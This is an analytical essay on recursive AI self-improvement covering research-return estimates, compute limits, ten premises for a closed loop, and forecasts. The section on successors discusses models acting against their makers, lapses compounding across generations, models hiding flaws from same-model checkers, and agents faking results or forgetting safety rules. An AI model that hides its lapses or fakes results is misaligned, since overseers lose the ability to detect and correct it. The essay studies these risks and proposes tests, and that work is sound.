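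Counting only researchers tends to make r look too high, because their experiment compute has also been growing. Suppose software efficiency tripled while research labour doubled and experiment compute tripled. If we count only labour, r is 1.58. If we weight labour and compute equally, total research input grew by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and r falls to 1.2.

Efficiency gains that depend on larger training runs cause another overestimate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new network design saves almost nothing in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If a company discovers such a design and then scales up, part of the measured gain comes from the extra computing and would be missing on a fixed number of chips.

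Davidson expects the error to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing grows little in that time. In another of his invented examples, a year's efficiency gain is 3.3 times when measured on the newer, larger run but 2.5 times at the older run's size. That would reduce r by about a quarter. Whether this matters depends on where r starts. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, but an r of 1.3 would fall to just under 1.

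It's also unclear how much of past progress AI agents could continue on their own. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of each year's public data and training recipe from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency. Agents can filter text and write synthetic examples, but some of the gain came from scraping more of the web, which won't yield new material indefinitely. The experiment covered only small pre-training runs, and the balance could be different at the frontier.

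Some measures understate software progress instead. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Most of that gain presumably came from post-training, so an estimate of r based only on pre-training error would miss it. Because estimates of r can err in either direction, one slightly above 1 isn't enough to predict acceleration.

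### If the supply of chips stays fixed

The table of doubling times assumes that experiments never slow the research down. If experiment compute is fixed and has the same weight as labour, doubling software efficiency makes research 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, r has to be above 1.8.

If labour and compute substitute poorly for each other, research speed approaches a ceiling. Once it is near that ceiling, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before, whatever the value of r, which here measures returns to all research input, not just to labour. The table below shows the time each doubling takes as a multiple of the previous one, so a number below 1 means acceleration.

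| r | Experiments are no constraint | Equal weights, Cobb-Douglas | Poor substitution, near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.59 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.32 |

In the last column, even a very high r doesn't produce acceleration. In the row for 1.5, the same returns produce acceleration in one model and a slowdown in the other two. The effect of a fixed chip supply is therefore the most important unknown in the calculation, though it gets less attention than r.

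The strict version of the limit is probably too pessimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a new design reaches the same capability with half the computing, a company can run twice as many tests of that kind on the same chips. That moves the threshold for r back towards 1. But this saving doesn't help with ideas that researchers can test only in a full-size run. If each full-size run takes a tenth of a company's yearly computing, the company can do ten a year, no matter how good its algorithms are.

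In reality, the chip supply is growing, by Kwa's estimate about threefold a year. With a weight of 0.45 on compute, that multiplies research input by 1.6 each year, even if researchers get no faster. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, abundant AI labour would give research a one-time boost, after which research input could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Anthropic similarly expects that if AI ever takes over its own development, the pace would depend on how much compute is available and how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

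## The assumptions behind a full loop, and who disputes them

Calculations of how fast progress could accelerate usually start from AI that does all of its own research. No company has such a system. The argument that one is coming has at least ten premises:

1. Agents can do each of the four jobs at small scale. *Observed*, though usually with some help from people.
2. Gains that agents find on small models hold on frontier models. *Partly observed*: some have held on larger models, but no developer has published a test of an agent's training recipe at frontier scale.
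3. The gains are real. *Partly observed*: some survive tests on new questions and others disappear.
4. A better model is also a better builder. *Extrapolation* beyond the first cycle or so, because few studies have compared an old builder with a new one.
5. Agents learn to choose the experiments worth running. *Extrapolation* for slow, expensive experiments, since agents have shown good judgement mainly on quick ones with a clear score.
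6. Each gain speeds up research enough to make up for limited chips and for ideas getting harder to find. *Extrapolation*, because nobody has measured either effect well.
7. Skill on tasks with clear scores extends to work without them. *Extrapolation.*
8. Measured trends continue instead of levelling off. *Extrapolation.*
9. Companies and governments let AI take over the last human steps. *Extrapolation.*
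10. Successors keep the aims and safeguards of their makers, so that small flaws do not accumulate. *Extrapolation.*

If all ten assumptions hold, each generation of AI builds a better one without people. The last four concern the loop as a whole. A loop could run for a while even if the tenth were false, but its makers would no longer get the systems they wanted.

### Work without a clear score

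Models improve fastest at work they can practise. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says practice requires that a model can restart the task, make many attempts, and be rewarded for the good ones. Speeding up a kernel meets all three conditions, while deciding whether a research question deserves a year of work meets none of them.

Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that this ability matters less than it seems. He writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours without this ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less, because a company wants a recipe that works and doesn't need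 a theory of why it works.

Patel's argument doesn't need skill to spread from scored tasks to unscored ones, as long as enough of AI research has a score. Cindy Wu objected that defining a score an AI can't game is most of the work. In his reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel lists possible scores, such as the prediction error on unseen text, how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one narrow score often work more generally. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, and first developed reasoning training on school mathematics and simple code.

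A score based on prediction error does not measure most of what post-training adds. The relativity test would require pre-training a new model for every idea, so an agent could not make many attempts.

The best evidence on the other side is still the pair of rejected papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents had automated reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents had a fairly accurate signal that their work was poor and still failed to fix it, which suggests that a better score alone would not have been enough. A shortage of ideas may not have been the main problem either, since one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first approach.

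Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and also found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker can verify the result and weakest where a model judges itself. In one study they cite, models that revised their own literary translations improved fluency and style more than accuracy.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. But their evidence on open-ended AI research comes from two papers at one point in time, which can show a gap but not whether it is growing.

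More trials would help settle this, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs on more papers with newer models. If agents could answer such questions 30% of the time, they would still fail on both papers in 49% of two-paper trials, but on all ten in only 3% of ten-paper trials. A single acceptance would also prove little, because when the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted ones. Graded scores would be more useful than accept-or-reject verdicts because they can show steady progress even when every paper is rejected.

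### Whether the trends continue

Anthropic says every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, and that it has not seen the curve bend. Its main example is the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a full working year in the second half of 2028. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, it would do so in mid-2030.

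Steady exponential growth so far is weak evidence that growth won't level off. Suppose a capability doubles every four months at first but follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, towards a ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, it is only about 18 days behind a curve that never levels off. At 50%, it is four months behind and can double only once more. Anthropic's own examples grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. That doesn't prove a slowdown, because individual models can fall above or below the trend, and a few points are weak evidence of a curve's shape.

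The same problem affects forecasts of when AI will take over the research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Patel. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. A straight line through just the February and August figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve reaches 95% around March 2027. Neither method allows for the possibility that the last few per cent of the work is much harder to automate than the first 26%.

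Outsiders can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some bottlenecks also go unnoticed until others are removed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives the example of power for data centres, which few people saw as important before companies started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centres. Anthropic says the trend could also stall for other reasons, for example slow chip production, a sudden loss of computing supply, or the need for a new idea to replace the Transformer.

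Researchers need better measurements before they can tell whether progress is levelling off. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handles tasks that take people "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks, so it could not have detected a slowdown beyond that length. With tasks that take people weeks, researchers could see whether the length of task AI can handle still doubles about every four months. The clearest sign of levelling off would be slower progress at a company whose staff, chips and use of AI were all still growing.

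### Handing over the last human steps

Companies intend to hand more of the work to AI. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic describing its "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train the same model with less computing. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing needed to a quarter. Anthropic expects Claude to find such multipliers "entirely by itself".

Competition adds to the pressure to skip human review. A week-long review of each new model is a small part of a four-month cycle but half of a two-week one, so a rival that skips it would get far ahead. Anthropic similarly argues that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Training runs are also easier to hide than missile silos, so each side would struggle to check that the others had stopped.

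The last human step may also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If a person approves every proposal because they don't have time to understand it, they are still formally in charge, but the loop would run the same way without them.

However, companies may lose less than it seems by keeping people in charge. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, yet a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. A company that can get most of the benefit of automation this way has less reason to give up its remaining control.

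Some of the people closest to the work also want to slow it down. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Many people doubt that a pause will happen. Scientific American quotes one sceptic who thinks Elon Musk "would never slow down". It also notes that Anthropic's call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, and that some researchers see such announcements as business strategy. The motive for proposing a pause doesn't determine whether it would work, but a company can easily promise to pause on a condition that is unlikely to be met.

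Companies' actions will be better evidence than their promises. Companies could publish which decisions still need a person's approval, such as starting a large run or changing a model's safety training, and how often that person refuses. If refusals fall to almost zero while the time spent on each review shrinks, people have largely handed over those decisions. A company holding back a model at its own safety threshold, or a treaty with working inspections, would be evidence against the premise. But thresholds may not work in time, because METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed one before saying so.

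### What successors inherit

Today's models occasionally act against their makers' wishes. Anthropic warns that if models build their successors, these lapses could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

A simple model shows when that would happen. Let f(0) be the share of the first model's actions that go wrong, m the factor by which each round of building multiplies that share, and c the fraction of the problem that checks remove before the next round. After n generations,

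f(n) = f(0) × [ m × (1 − c) ]ⁿ

Suppose one action in 1,000 goes wrong at first, and each generation multiplies that rate by m = 1.5. Without checks, 5.8% of actions go wrong after ten generations. If checks remove a share c = 40% of the lapses in each generation, the rate falls to 0.035% instead. The lapses die out whenever c is greater than 1 − 1/m, which is one third here.

The optimistic case is that this requirement is modest and better models will help meet it. Agents have already removed nearly as much misbehaviour from an early version of Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's own process did. Anthropic thinks later models might find alignment methods that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop development if they find none.

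On the pessimistic view, c will fall as models improve, because a more capable model may be better at hiding its lapses and a checker built from the same model may share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues call the result a self-confirming loop.

Agents can neglect safety without any bad intentions, as some did in RSI Arena, where safety was not part of the instructions. They can also forget explicit instructions. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. Those lapses did no harm, but an agent that forgets a page limit within six days could also forget a safety requirement during a project that lasts months.

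Misalignment could also slow the loop down. For instance, an agent that fakes its results gives the next generation bad data to build on. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss this possible slowdown in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly behave well.

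Researchers could use small models to test whether flaws pass from one generation to the next. They could plant a known flaw in the first model, let several generations build their successors without correction, and test each one with questions that no builder has seen. The premise would gain support if the flaw faded, and lose it if the flaw spread or changed into something the tests no longer caught. The longest public experiment in which a model retrained itself and then took over the next round lasted only two cycles, which is too few to show either result.

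### Which premises the forecasters doubt

The forecasts below are about different events, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation | Each speed-up leads to the next |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Nobody slows development |
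| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | AI fully automates its own research soon, perhaps in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Enough of AI research has a clear score |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | Better software alone can't sustain the loop for long |
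| Kapoor and colleagues | No date | Skill on scored tasks doesn't extend to open-ended research |
| Salvaggio | No date | The loop needs signals and variety from outside |

Cotra starts from her rough estimate of a tenfold labour speed-up at Anthropic, then extrapolates that better models would speed researchers up further and so bring still better models sooner. She calls this extrapolation naive. It assumes that METR's estimate is right and that the gains keep compounding, so it is best read as a description of what would happen if nothing slowed the process.

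When Patel debated Greenblatt for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he expected limits on computing and on data from human experts to hold progress back. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. His study of public pre-training data with Han also answers part of his objection about data. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers produce without expertise in other fields, though experts may matter more in post-training.

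Erdil thinks AI will keep improving quickly. He expects models in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But he doubts that AI with a fixed supply of chips and little new data can keep making its own research more efficient over many orders of magnitude. In the debate, he put the chance of that at 10–20% over three years.

Small differences on each premise can produce large differences in the forecast. Someone who gives four independent premises a 60% chance each gets 13% for all four, while someone who gives each 85% gets 52%. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ by about that much, though neither calculated it this way. The actual premises aren't independent, because a model with good research judgement would make several of them more likely.

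Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. This claim is about the world beyond AI laboratories, so it could be true even if a laboratory closed the full loop.

Salvaggio questions what the "self" in self-improvement is, pointing out that the agents are many copies of one trained model. He argues that, left to themselves, they converge on the same ideas, like a microphone picking up its own speaker. The weak-supervision experiment partly supports him, since its agents did best when people gave them different starting directions, though they beat the human researchers even without them. A loop can also get outside signals without people, for example by timing a kernel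 on a real chip. His objection is strongest where no such measurement exists, which makes it similar to that of Kapoor and colleagues.

Anthropic describes three futures that differ on the same points. In the first, the trend stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work while people choose directions and judge results, and Anthropic says its evidence points to this outcome. AI systems build their successors by themselves only in the third. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, goes further in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), giving a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.
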